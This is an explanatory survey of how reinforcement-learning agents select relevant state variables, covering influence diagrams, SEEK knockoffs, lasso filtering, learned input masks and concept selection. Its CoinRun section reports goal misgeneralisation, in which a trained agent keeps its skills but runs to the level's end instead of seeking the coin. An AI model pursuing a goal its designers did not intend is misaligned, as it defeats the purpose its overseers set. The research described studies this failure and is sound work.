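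With several decisions, one therefore has to delete non-requisite links one at a time, in any order, until only requisite links remain. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves that a diagram allows a chance variable to have positive value of information for a decision exactly when its link to that decision remains after these deletions. In the paper's example of an AI system that receives orders from a human, the link from the orders remains because the orders can carry information about the reward.

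The theorem applies only to soluble diagrams. In a soluble diagram, one can put the decisions in an order such that the best rule for each decision doesn't depend on which rules the earlier decisions followed. Formally, each decision $D^i$ gets an extra parent $\Pi^i$ that represents its rule, and the diagram is soluble if some order satisfies

$$\Pi^{<i} \perp U(D^i) \mid Fa(D^i)$$

for every decision. $\Pi^{<i}$ contains the rules of the earlier decisions, $U(D^i)$ contains the utilities downstream of $D^i$, and $Fa(D^i)$ contains $D^i$ and its observations. An agent that remembers all its earlier observations and decisions always satisfies this condition. Now suppose the night worker sees only the flag. What red means depends on the day worker's rule, so she can't work out the best valve setting without knowing that rule, and the diagram is not soluble. For diagrams like this, Carey, Lee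 and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, prove that some of the conditions in a proposed test are necessary, but they leave the others open.

Even in soluble diagrams, the theorem does not cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. If two successive decisions affect the same utility, the test marks the first as requisite for the second. But the agent can fix the first decision at its best value in advance, so it does not need to remember that decision when making the second.

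### Building a state from the diagram

In reinforcement learning, the inputs must often do more than support each decision. If value estimates are used to train one another, a sufficient state is a safe choice of inputs. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the Markov assumption behind such a state is a claim about independence. D-separation can therefore be used to look for a sufficient state in a diagram.

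Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026), in *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States*, do this with a diagram that has a separate node for every variable at every time step. The state $S_t$ may contain any variables observed up to step $t$, including old ones. It is valid if two things are true. Given $S_t$ and the current action, earlier states and actions must not help to predict $S_{t+1}$. And the best actions given $S_t$ must be the same as the best actions given the full recent history. Xu and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that an action affects no observed variables before the next step. They then prove that the states are valid in every model the diagram allows if and only if four conditions hold:

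1. $S_t$ contains every parent of the current reward, apart from actions.
2. $S_t$ contains the parents of the next state. To find them, take the variables in $S_{t+1}$ that are not in $S_t$ and add their parents from step $t+1$, then the parents of those from the same step, and so on. Any parent of these variables from step $t$ or earlier must be in $S_t$, apart from actions.
3. If $S_{t+1}$ brings in an old variable that $S_t$ lacks, $S_t$ must contain enough of the variables from earlier states to make the newcomer independent of the rest of them.
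4. A variable that belongs to the state at two different steps belongs to it at every step in between.

In the three-variable example, the first condition selects $x_1$, and the second adds $x_2$ because it is the parent of the next $x_1$. The fourth condition prevents a variable from dropping out of the state and coming back later. If that happened, an older state would help predict the later one, and the Markov property would fail.

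### Working backwards through three days

Xu and colleagues also give a procedure for building the states. It starts after the last step with an empty set and works backwards. At each step it keeps the parents of the current reward, any old variables that the next state contains, and the parents that the second condition requires.

Suppose a robot looks after a garden from Monday to Wednesday. Each day it records the soil moisture, rain, air pressure and a flickering lamp, then decides how much to water. The day's reward depends on that day's moisture and watering. Moisture depends on the previous day's moisture and watering, and on the same day's rain. Rain depends on the air pressure two days earlier.

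| Day | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Wednesday's moisture | It affects Wednesday's reward |
| Tuesday | Tuesday's moisture, Monday's pressure | They affect Wednesday's moisture and Wednesday's rain |
| Monday | Monday's moisture, Monday's pressure | The moisture affects Monday's reward and Tuesday's moisture; Tuesday's state contains the pressure |

By Wednesday the robot has taken 12 readings and needs only one of them. Wednesday's rain affects the moisture, but once the robot has measured the moisture, also knowing about the rain doesn't help it predict the reward. The procedure still has to trace the causes of that rain, so Tuesday's state includes Monday's pressure. The lamp never appears in a state, and neither does Tuesday's pressure, because it would only affect Thursday's rain.

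Xu and colleagues prove that the states built this way are valid and minimal. Minimal means that removing any variable at any step makes the states invalid in at least one model the diagram allows. The proof uses a variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and two actions, each correct for one of the two values. An agent that sees the variable earns 1, while an agent that doesn't can earn on average at most the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which is 0.5 if $p = 0.5$.

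So the theorem doesn't imply that the robot in a particular garden needs Monday's pressure. If pressure has almost no effect on rain there, leaving it out will do almost no harm. There can also be more than one minimal state. Xu and colleagues give the example of two binary sensors that always show opposite values, either of which is enough on its own. And a minimal state is not always the best input for learning. In their experiments, neural networks given only this state often did no better than networks given the whole recent history.

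### If the diagram is wrong

An extra arrow in the diagram is usually a less serious mistake than a missing one. It may make the state larger than necessary, but the state remains valid because the diagram still allows every model that the correct diagram allows. A missing arrow can lead to the removal of a variable that the agent needs. In the grade example, the conclusion that gender isn't requisite assumes that there is no arrow from gender to education. If boys and girls at the same school were taught differently, the path gender → education → grade → accuracy would be open, and gender would be requisite.

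Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know many of the diagram's arrows because they chose the agent's inputs and objective. The program's designer knows, for instance, that the walking distance comes from the step count alone. Arrows in the outside world are harder to establish. Xu and colleagues assume that the diagram is known and describe learning it from complex data over time as an open problem, partly because the behaviour policy influences which data the agent collects. Even so, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* argues that learning an optimal policy in an unknown environment generally requires some causal knowledge, either of the environment's structure or of how the data were collected.

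Xu and colleagues also assume there are no hidden common causes. They describe a chain $X_0 \to X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$ in which one hidden source of noise affects all four variables. If the diagram leaves out the noise, the current value appears to be enough to predict the next one, but earlier values may contain further information about the noise. In the garden, a neighbour's sprinkler might run all week or not at all. If the robot has no record of the sprinkler, Monday's moisture can help it predict Wednesday's even when it knows Tuesday's.

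A causal diagram can't easily show that a variable matters only some of the time. In Taxi, for example, the diagram needs an arrow from the passenger's destination wherever it could matter, so it can't show that the taxi may ignore the destination on the way to the pickup. Jong and Stone's test could detect this because it compared action values in individual states.

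## How do statistical methods select state variables from data?

Designers who can't draw a reliable causal diagram have to find the relevant variables from records of the agent's experience. Each record contains the state variables at one step, the action, the reward and the state variables at the next step. Many statistical tools can select the variables that predict an outcome. But reinforcement learning has two kinds of outcome, the reward and the next state, and the two most obvious ways of applying these tools select the wrong variables.

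### Two natural methods that fail

*Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates both failures in a simulation with 20 state variables. Variable 1 affects the current reward. Variable 2 affects the next value of variable 1, so it affects the reward one step later. Variables 3 to 11 are autoregressive, meaning here that each variable's next value depends only on its own current value. Variables 12 to 20 are white noise, drawn anew at every step. The minimal state therefore consists of variables 1 and 2.

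The first method selects the variables that predict the immediate reward. In the simulation, it usually selected only variable 1. It would also miss $x_2$ in the earlier three-variable example.

The second method selects every variable that helps predict the reward or any part of the next state. It usually selected variables 1 to 11. It dropped the white noise, which predicts nothing, but kept the autoregressive variables because their current values help predict their next values. The resulting state is sufficient but far from minimal.

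Ma and colleagues' remedy, the SEEK algorithm, selects variables in rounds. The first round selects the variables that predict the reward. The second selects the variables that predict the next values of those variables, and the rounds continue until one adds nothing new. In the simulation, the first round should select variable 1, the second should add variable 2, and the third should add nothing. SEEK should leave out variables 3 to 11 because it never predicts their values. Over 20 simulated datasets, it selected exactly variables 1 and 2 more often than any other set.

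SEEK follows arrows backwards from the reward, much as Xu and colleagues' procedure does, but it has to estimate the arrows from data. It needs at most one round per variable, so 20 variables take at most 20 rounds, whereas testing every subset of them would take more than a million tests. Ma and colleagues prove that SEEK finds the minimal state if each round's selection is correct and every state can be reached from every state in one step. The second condition rules out cases with more than one minimal state, such as Xu and colleagues' two opposite sensors.

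### How knockoffs limit false selections

Each round needs a rule for how strongly a variable must predict the outcome, because among a thousand irrelevant variables, some will correlate with the reward by chance. SEEK estimates how many with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the variables. A knockoff has the same statistical relationships with the other variables as the original but contains no extra information about the reward. More precisely, swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the variables and knockoffs unchanged.

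The algorithm fits one predictive model to the originals and the knockoffs together. It then subtracts the importance of each knockoff from the importance of its original:

$$W_j = Z_j - \tilde{Z}_j$$

If variable $j$ is irrelevant, the copy is as likely as the original to look more important, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of variables with $W_j \le -t$ is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant variables have $W_j \ge t$. SEEK uses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

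$$\frac{\#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and selects the variables with $W_j \ge t$. Here $q$ is the target for the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected variables that are irrelevant. Suppose ten variables have a $W_j$ of at least 0.5 and two have a $W_j$ of −0.5 or less. About two of the ten are then probably false selections. This is acceptable if $q = 0.2$, but if $q = 0.1$ the threshold has to be higher.

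A stricter version adds 1 to the numerator. It controls the false discovery rate itself, while the basic rule controls a more lenient measure. But the stricter version selects nothing unless at least $1/q$ variables pass the threshold. At $q = 0.1$ that means ten variables, so it could never return just the two relevant variables in the simulation.

SEEK also makes the knockoffs separately for each action. Otherwise, a variable might seem to affect the reward only because the behaviour policy used it to choose the action. For example, if an office turns on its heating only on weekdays, the day of the week predicts the energy bill. But among days with the heating on, the day of the week may not help predict the bill.

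### Dependence over time

The standard theory of knockoffs assumes independent records, but successive states in an episode tend to be alike. SEEK therefore splits the records into $K$ subsets by time step. With $K = 5$, the first subset gets steps 0, 5, 10 and so on, and the second gets steps 1, 6, 11 and so on, so records from the same episode are at least five steps apart within a subset. SEEK runs the selection on each subset and keeps the variables selected in at least a set fraction of them, typically half.

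This works if the dependence between records fades exponentially with the time between them. $K$ then only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of records. However, each selection uses only $1/K$ of the data. In one of Ma and colleagues' simulated tasks, the algorithm set $K$ to about 50.

As the data grow and the target $q$ shrinks, the probability that SEEK selects any irrelevant variable goes to zero. For linear systems, Ma and colleagues also prove that the probability of selecting the whole minimal state goes to one. This result requires each relevant variable to have at least one route to the reward on which every effect is strong enough to detect. So if a variable affects the reward both directly and through another variable, one of the two routes can be weak.

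The proofs also assume that an irrelevant variable doesn't affect the spread of the reward. A value estimate needs only the average reward, but knockoffs detect any kind of dependence. SEEK may therefore keep a variable that increases the reward's spread without changing its average.

### Results in larger tasks

Ma and colleagues also tested SEEK with 600 to 1,000 variables and an equal number of episodes. One task extends the 20-variable example. Two others are standard tests, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft), with irrelevant variables added. The table gives the results for 600 variables, with autoregressive noise in the two standard tests. The last column compares the reward of a policy learned from the selected variables with that of a policy learned from all the variables.

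| Task | Method | Relevant variables found | Irrelevant variables kept | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended example (2 relevant) | SEEK | 100% | 0% | +0.02 |
| | Predict the reward | 50% | 0% | +0.02 |
| | Predict reward and next state | 100% | 100% | −0.03 |
| CartPole (4 relevant) | SEEK | 100% | 0% | +115 |
| | Predict the reward | 75% | 0% | +101 |
| | Predict reward and next state | 100% | 100% | +1 |
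| LunarLander (8 relevant) | SEEK | 100% | 0% | +435 |
| | Predict the reward | 12% | 0% | −307 |
| | Predict reward and next state | 100% | 100% | −2 |

In the extended example, the reward-only method missed variable 2, but its policy did as well as SEEK's, so a variable can belong to the minimal state and still make little difference to the agent's choices. In LunarLander, by contrast, missing seven of the eight relevant variables was far worse than keeping all the noise. Puzzlingly, the method that predicts the whole next state kept every irrelevant variable in the extended example, including the white noise it had dropped in the smaller version.

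The researchers also applied SEEK to hospital records of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The records contain 47 variables, and the actions are 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. SEEK kept three variables, two of which measure urine output. The policy learned from these three had an estimated total reward of 0.31, compared with −2.34 for the policy learned from all 47. A rival method selected three entirely different variables, and its policy scored −1.26. Nobody treated patients with these policies. The scores are estimated from the historical records, so an error in the estimation method could favour one set of variables over another.

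### When predicting the reward is enough

Zhou (2024), in *Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studies a setting in which the first of the two failed methods works. Her example is a boat whose camera also records the ripples it makes. The ripples depend on the boat's movements and on earlier ripples, but they don't affect the steering or the reward. Knowing about the ripples is therefore necessary for predicting the next image but not for steering.

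Let $\rho$ be the set of relevant variables and $\rho^c$ the rest. If the next state is a linear function of the current one plus noise, the matrix for each action $a$ has the form

$$M_a = \begin{bmatrix} M_a^{\rho \to \rho} & 0 \\ M_a^{\rho \to \rho^c} & M_a^{\rho^c \to \rho^c} \end{bmatrix}$$

The zero means the irrelevant variables never affect the relevant ones. The optimal value function is sparse, meaning it depends on only a few of the variables, even if the other blocks are full of non-zero numbers and the dynamics are complicated. At the last step, the value is just the reward, which depends only on $\rho$. One step earlier, it is the reward plus the value of the next state. That value depends only on the next state's variables in $\rho$, which depend only on their current values and the action. The same argument applies at every earlier step.

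Zhou's algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it predicts the reward with a lasso, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to zero. It discards the variables whose coefficients are zero or small, then fits the action values by ordinary regression on the rest.

Applying the lasso directly to the action values is riskier because the regression target at each step includes the estimated value of the next state, so errors can spread to earlier steps. If the estimate for the last step varies when it shouldn't, every variable that predicts this variation will look relevant one step earlier.

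Zhou compared the two approaches in a simulation with 50 state variables, 10 of them relevant. Both found the relevant variables about equally well, but the direct approach also kept many irrelevant ones. With few episodes, the squared error of the reward-filtered estimates was about ten times smaller. She also proved a bound on how much reward the learned policy can lose, which depends mainly on the number of relevant variables and only logarithmically on the total number.

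The method's main weakness is that it requires every variable in $\rho$ to have a detectable effect on the immediate reward. In Ma and colleagues' example, the lasso would find variable 1 and miss variable 2. Zhou presents the method as suited to tasks with this structure and suggests comparing it with other models when the structure is in doubt.

### Selecting variables for the value itself

Other methods look directly for the variables on which a policy's value depends. Jung and Stone (2012), in *Feature Selection for Value Function Approximation Using Bayesian Model Selection*, use a Gaussian process, a model that predicts similar values for similar states. (This is not the Jong of the Taxi experiments, though Stone worked on both.) Each variable $i$ has a weight $a_i$, and the similarity of two states $x$ and $x'$ depends on

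$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i (x_i - x_i')^2\right)$$

If $a_i$ is close to zero, even a large difference in variable $i$ doesn't make two states less similar, so the estimate effectively ignores that variable. Jung and Stone choose the weights that make the observed rewards most probable under the model. This criterion also penalizes complexity, so a weight tends to shrink if its variable doesn't improve the fit.

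One test of weighting each state variable separately used an 11-by-11 grid where the agent walks towards the middle column and drifts randomly up or down. The reward is −1 per step until it arrives, so the value depends only on the horizontal position. From 500 steps of data, the horizontal position got a weight of 3.53 and the vertical position a weight of less than 0.00001. The mean squared error was 0.019, compared with 0.030 when both positions had to share one weight.

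Separate weights for angle and speed didn't help in a second task, swinging up a pendulum, because the value varied mainly with a combination of the two. A version that could construct such combinations had about a quarter of the error, measured on a grid covering the whole range of states. Jung and Stone warn that their method has no theoretical guarantees.

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, do provide guarantees. Their method uses records from one policy to estimate the value of another, called the target policy. They assume that the target policy's action values depend on only a few variables. They give two conditions, either of which is enough to make this true:

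1. The reward and the whole next state depend only on the selected variables and the action.
2. The reward, the target policy and the next values of the selected variables depend only on the selected variables (and on the action, except in the case of the policy).

In the 20-variable example, the first condition allows us to drop only the white noise, because the next values of variables 3 to 11 depend on their current values. But dropping the noise is valid for any target policy, even one that reacts to it, because the current noise doesn't help predict the policy's later actions. The second condition also allows us to drop variables 3 to 11, if the target policy uses only variables 1 and 2. If the policy reacted to variable 3, the action values could depend on that variable, as they did on the corridor's lamp when a policy followed the lamp.

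Zhao and colleagues also assume that the action values are a sum of separate curves, one for each variable:

$$Q^\pi(x,a) = \alpha_a + \sum_k q_{k,a}(x_k)$$

Each curve is a combination of several simple functions. The method penalises the coefficients of each curve as a group, so it tends to drop a variable completely rather than keep part of its curve. The error bound depends on the number of variables only through a logarithm, so squaring that number at most doubles the logarithmic factor. Zhao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values if either the number of episodes or their length grows. A screening step then keeps every variable whose curve is large enough. It keeps all the relevant variables with high probability, but may also keep some irrelevant ones.

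In a CartPole test with 4 relevant variables and 76 irrelevant ones, the true value of the starting state was about 33.5. An older method that doesn't exploit sparsity had a typical error of 358 in one setting, while the new method stayed stable throughout. This stability is encouraging because CartPole's action values are not a sum of separate curves, but the test measured the error at only one state.

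The additive assumption can still hide a relevant variable. In the key corridor, the value of the best play is $0.93 + 0.01L$ with the key and $0.93 - 0.01L$ without it. Moving towards the door therefore raises the value with the key and lowers it by the same amount without the key. If the data contain every location equally often with and without the key, the best additive fit has a flat curve for location, and a screening step based on that fit would drop location.

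### Selecting variables while exploring

An agent that collects its own data can seek out the data it needs to select variables. Guo and Brunskill (2017) propose an algorithm that does this, FS-EE (Feature Selection Explore and Exploit), in *Sample Efficient Feature Selection for Factored MDPs*. The parents of a variable are the variables that directly affect its next value, and the in-degree is the largest number of parents that any variable has. To learn how a variable with three yes-or-no parents behaves, an agent needs data on all eight combinations of their values, and each additional yes-or-no parent doubles that number. An agent making tea may need only the water temperature, which has few parents, and not the weather outside, which has many.

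FS-EE first assumes that one parent per variable is enough, then two, and so on. Under each assumption, it tries to reach rarely seen combinations of values. If it repeatedly fails to reach them, at least one of its models must be wrong. It then checks whether adding parents to a model changes the predictions, and if so rejects the smaller set. If it rejects every set of the assumed size for a variable, it sets that variable aside and learns to act with the rest. It reconsiders these variables when it increases the assumed size.

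Guo and Brunskill prove that the agent earns close to the best possible average reward once the guess reaches the in-degree $J$ of the necessary variables. Their bound on the number of steps this takes grows exponentially with $J$ but doesn't depend on the in-degree of the unnecessary variables. With $n$ variables that each have $d$ possible values, the bound contains the factor $n^{4J} d^{8J}$. For 20 yes-or-no variables, each extra parent multiplies this factor by about 41 million. The theorem shows which variables determine the difficulty of learning, but the bound is far too large to be useful for planning experiments.

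Guo and Brunskill's experiment was small, with one necessary and two unnecessary variables, and it left out the targeted exploration. The agent that selected variables did better for the first 2,000 steps. Its reward then dipped temporarily because the guessed number of parents rose to two and the discarded variables came back.

### What the methods assume

| Method | Data | Main structural assumption | Possible mistake if it fails |
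|---|---|---|---|
| SEEK | Existing records | Dependence between records fades quickly | Too many false selections |
| Zhou | Existing records | Every necessary variable affects the immediate reward | Missing variables that act later |
| Jung and Stone | Records of the policy under evaluation | Similar states have similar values | Misleading weights |
| Zhao and colleagues | Existing records | Each variable has a separate effect on the value | Missing variables that matter only in combination |
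| FS-EE | The agent's own exploration | Every state is reachable, and wrong models are detectable with a few extra parents | Models with missing parents |

All of these methods also need adequate coverage, meaning the data must contain enough variation in the relevant variables and actions. Suppose a warning light lowers the reward by 1, and other influences give the reward a standard deviation of 2. If the light is on in 500 of 1,000 independent records, the standard error of its estimated effect is about 0.13, so the effect is easy to detect. If it is on in only 5 records, the standard error is about 0.9, and the selection method will probably drop the light. If it is never on, no method can detect its effect from those records.

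Guo and Brunskill describe a similar case in which a switch changes how all the other variables behave but is almost always off. An agent that rarely sees the switch on can't tell whether it matters, so FS-EE treats its early rejections as temporary.

Poor coverage of actions has the same effect, because a variable may matter only after an action that the behaviour policy rarely takes. Coverage also fails when two variables always change together, because the data can't show which of them matters. A penalised regression may then keep the wrong one, and the mistake will become apparent only when the variables stop changing together. Zhao and colleagues point out that longer episodes don't help if the behaviour policy never produces the missing variation.

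In SEEK, a mistake in one round can affect the next. If poor coverage hides variable 1 in the first round, SEEK won't look for the predictors of variable 1, so it will probably miss variable 2 as well. If it selects a variable by mistake, it may also select that variable's predictors. Such errors were unlikely in Ma and colleagues' simulations because the behaviour policy mixed the best known policy with 30% random behaviour, whereas hospital records contain no deliberately random treatment.

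Even when the selected variables are right, the value estimates may be poor in states the data don't cover. Jung and Stone trained their pendulum models on about 25 episodes of a very good policy. The mean squared error was about 0.25 in the states that policy visited, but between 12 and 49 over the whole range of states.

The methods that use existing records also assume no hidden confounders. In the sepsis data, for example, doctors may have given more fluid to patients who looked pale. If nobody recorded this, a selection method may keep another variable only because it correlates with paleness. More records of the same kind would not remove the correlation.

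Finally, these methods need variables that someone has already defined. Urine output means the same thing in every medical record, and a doctor can judge whether it belongs in the selected set. But a pixel in a camera image may show a cart at one moment and the wall behind it the next, so a fixed list of relevant pixels would be of little use. Zhao and colleagues' method can also keep or drop whole groups of inputs, including features computed by a neural network, but another method has to construct those features first.

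## Do neural networks learn to ignore inputs that do not matter?

Many designers give a neural network every available measurement instead of selecting variables, and rely on training to reduce the influence of the useless ones. Training can make a network ignore an input by bringing the weights on it to zero, and with enough data and training no useless input should keep a large weight. In practice, training removes the influence of harmless distractors slowly and incompletely. If an input predicts the reward in training but doesn't affect it, training pushes the network to use that input.

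### The cost of forty harmless distractors

Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, measured how much harm distractors do in 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk or a jointed arm reach a target. They added 40 distractors to the state variables of each task. Half were random noise, redrawn at every step. The other half were fixed linear functions of the agent's action, so the agent controlled them, but they had no effect on reward or on any relevant variable.

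They trained agents with PPO and with two off-policy methods, SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). All three methods train an actor network, which chooses the actions, and a critic network, which estimates values. The runs lasted 1 million steps for SAC and TD3 and 3 million for PPO, with 10 random seeds. With every method, agents that received all the inputs did worse on average across the tasks than agents that received only the relevant ones.

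Senapati and Hanna's remedy is a learned mask, which multiplies each input by a number between 0 and 1 before it reaches the networks:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \sigma(\theta_i)\,x_i, \qquad \sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

Each $\theta_i$ starts at 0, which halves every input. Training then adjusts it along with the networks' other weights, using only the usual objective. A strongly negative $\theta_i$ reduces its input to nearly zero, and a strongly positive one leaves it almost unchanged. The mask is the same in every state.

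With all three methods, the mask recovered much of the lost performance. It helps only by changing how the networks learn, not what they can represent, since the next layer could undo any mask by using larger weights. In one arm-reaching task, all but two of the mask weights ended close to 0 or 1. In a harder swimming task they stayed in between, although the relevant inputs still tended to have higher weights than the distractors.

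Senapati and Hanna also tested CBM, a method by Wang and colleagues that builds a causal mask. CBM learns models of the reward and of how the variables change, then uses statistical tests to decide which variables those models need. The learned mask is simpler and needs no model of the environment. CBM did almost as well as the learned mask on the cheetah and walker tasks, which CBM's developers had used, but much worse over all 12 tasks. This comparison used only SAC, and most of the tasks were new to CBM, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

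Training the mask to reduce the actor's errors worked about as well as training it to reduce the critic's. Separate masks for the two networks also worked, but when both networks trained one shared mask, the agents got almost no reward. Senapati and Hanna conclude that the two networks pull the mask in conflicting directions. An actor and a critic can need different inputs. For example, the taxi's destination affects the value before it affects the choice of action. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because a mask trained by either network alone worked well for both.

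### Why noise slows learning even with unlimited data

With little data, a distractor can look relevant by chance. Senapati and Hanna show that it can also slow learning when chance plays no part. They consider a quantity $Y = mX + c$, where $X$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a distractor $D$ that is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model is $w_0 + w_1X + w_2D$, and the correct weights are $w_0 = c$, $w_1 = m$ and $w_2 = 0$. If the learner could average over infinitely many examples at each step, its updates with step size $\alpha$ would be

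$$w_0 \leftarrow w_0 - \alpha\left(w_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_2 - c\right), \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 - \alpha\left(\tfrac{1}{2}w_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}w_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}c\right)$$

The distractor doesn't affect the update for $w_1$, but $w_0$ and $w_2$ interfere with each other. Suppose $c = 1$, and the learner has $w_0 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 1$. Since $D$ is 0.5 on average, $w_0 + w_2 D$ is 1 on average, which is correct. The update for $w_0$ is zero, even though $w_0$ is half of what it should be. The learner can improve only by reducing $w_2$, which falls by $0.083\alpha$. Without the distractor, $w_0$ would have risen by $0.5\alpha$.

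Solving the two equations together shows that each step multiplies the slowest part of the error by about $1 - 0.066\alpha$, compared with $1 - \alpha$ without the distractor, so removing that part takes about 15 times as many steps. This happens because the distractor's average isn't zero, which lets it partly replace the constant $c$. In this example, rescaling $D$ to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 would remove the slowdown. The linear case proves that noise can slow learning even without misleading chance correlations, but other causes may matter more in the control tasks.

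When the distractor contributes a lot to the prediction, the learning rule usually lowers its mask weight. A masked model learned faster in simulations with 50 random seeds, though the equations don't guarantee this. In a separate test, Senapati and Hanna added 20 distractors to a small task whose true action values they could calculate. The mask significantly reduced the errors of a DQN's value estimates in most of the 20 states they checked. But forcing the mask weights too strongly towards 0 or 1 could push them to the wrong extreme.

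### When the minimal state is not the best input

The control experiments suggest that a network should receive only the inputs it needs. Xu and colleagues tested this idea with the states they had proved minimal and found less support for it.

The researchers generated random systems with ten variables per time step. A variable could depend on others from the same step, the previous step, and either five or ten steps earlier. Episodes lasted 25 or 30 steps, so there were four combinations of delay and episode length. One group of agents received every reading in a window long enough to cover the delays. Another received only the minimal state, which the researchers worked out from the true causal diagram. In linear systems, the agents with the minimal state did worse than those with the full window in three of the four combinations, even after 500,000 episodes.

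Xu and colleagues then tried a compromise called MOSE (multi-order state exposure). It scores each reading in the whole window by how useful it seems for estimating values. It passes readings that score above a learned threshold to the network and replaces the others with zeros. The network also receives a list of the removed readings, so that it can tell them from readings that really were zero. A variant, Causal MOSE, never removes variables in the minimal state and adds a training update that uses the minimal state alone.

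MOSE did better than both the full window and the minimal state in all four linear settings, and Causal MOSE did better still. In nonlinear systems the differences were small, though MOSE eventually outperformed the two simpler choices. The researchers also tested MOSE on two Atari games, where it selected from the past contents of a network's memory instead of from named variables. The average score rose from 12,435 to 15,640 in BattleZone and from 5,557 to 7,483 in Krull. The BattleZone result is uncertain because the reported margin on MOSE's score, ±5,410 points, is larger than the gain.

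Xu and colleagues think the minimal state makes a network fit its early experience too closely. In the linear systems, networks with the minimal state increasingly made larger errors on new data than on their training data. With MOSE, this gap mostly stayed near zero, but it also appeared at some steps late in training, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

Redundant inputs can also make a value easier to compute. In the key corridor, a network that receives only the location and the key must learn how to combine them. If it also receives the number of steps still needed to finish, it can calculate the value from that number alone. The number adds no information beyond the location and the key, so a minimal state would not contain all three.

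This may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Senapati and Hanna removed noise and copies of the action, which carry no information about the relevant variables. The full window in Xu and colleagues' systems contained older readings and causes of the relevant variables, which a network can use in more than one way. So the case for removing noise is stronger than the case for removing redundant inputs. A minimal state may be most useful as a list of inputs that must stay, which is how Causal MOSE uses it.

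The results also differ on whether the selection should depend on the situation. MOSE did better with scores that depend on the recent history than with one fixed score per reading. In the control tasks with TD3, the fixed mask did as well as a method that computes a new mask for each observation, and with SAC it did better. The same inputs were useless at every step of those tasks, so there was nothing to gain from changing the mask. A fixed mask would be too crude for Taxi, where the agent can ignore the destination only until it picks up the passenger.

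### Selecting concepts that people can understand

A small set of inputs can be worth having even if it doesn't help the network, because people can check it. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that act on concepts, which are properties a person can understand, such as "the agent holds the key". Another model first has to recognise these concepts in the raw observation. The designer allows $k$ of them, and the algorithm, DRS (decision-relevant selection), chooses which ones to use by minimising

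$$\sum_{s,s'} D_{s,s'}\,(1 - Y_{s,s'})$$

$D_{s,s'}$ is the error caused by treating the states $s$ and $s'$ as one, and $Y_{s,s'}$ is 1 if the chosen concepts distinguish them and 0 if not. The sum therefore counts only errors from states that look the same to the agent. Another setting makes the algorithm separate states that need different actions.

Suppose an agent in cell 6 of the corridor may use only one of two concepts, "holds the key" and "the lamp is on". There are four states, one for each combination. The largest difference between two states' action values, $D$, is 1.00 for states that differ in the key, because moving right is worth 0.99 with it and −0.01 without it, and 0 for states that differ only in the lamp. Choosing the lamp merges two pairs of states that differ in the key, for a total error of 2, while choosing the key merges two pairs that differ only in the lamp, for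 a total error of 0.

With $k$ yes-or-no concepts there are up to $2^k$ combinations, but Raman and colleagues note that far fewer occur in practice, because some are physically impossible and the agent's policy reaches only some of the rest. A second version of the algorithm allows for mistakes in recognising the concepts, which matters because a relevant concept is of little use if the model that recognises it is often wrong.

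### CoinRun and the wrong goal

The useless inputs discussed so far were harmless, and using them brought no benefit. Using a spurious feature, however, raises the reward in training, so nothing in these methods favors removing it. Senapati and Hanna's mask, for example, would probably keep the feature, because the mask learns from the same objective as the rest of the network.

A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A program can generate any number of different levels, but the coin is always at the far right.

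Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

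In training, reaching the end of a level always meant reaching the coin too, so the agent couldn't learn from the rewards which of the two mattered. More levels of the same kind would not have helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in a larger share of the training levels, the failure became less common.

Later experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed the failure and showed that a limited change to the training levels can prevent it. When the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level.

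*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, shows that the agent's score is easy to misread. The paper trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right end. When the coin was moved, the agent still collected it in 59.13% of levels, but this is weak evidence that it was looking for the coin, because a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent often came across the coin on its way to the right, and when it missed the coin, it kept going. The paper suggests that the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

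### Training against misleading correlations between inputs

Misleading correlations between state variables can come from a hidden common cause or, as a later section explains, from the agent's own policy. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) study hidden causes, using the example of a self-driving car trained on roads that are busy by day and quiet at night. Daylight and traffic go together because of people's daily routines, not because daylight causes traffic. The car may fail when an event causes heavy traffic at night.

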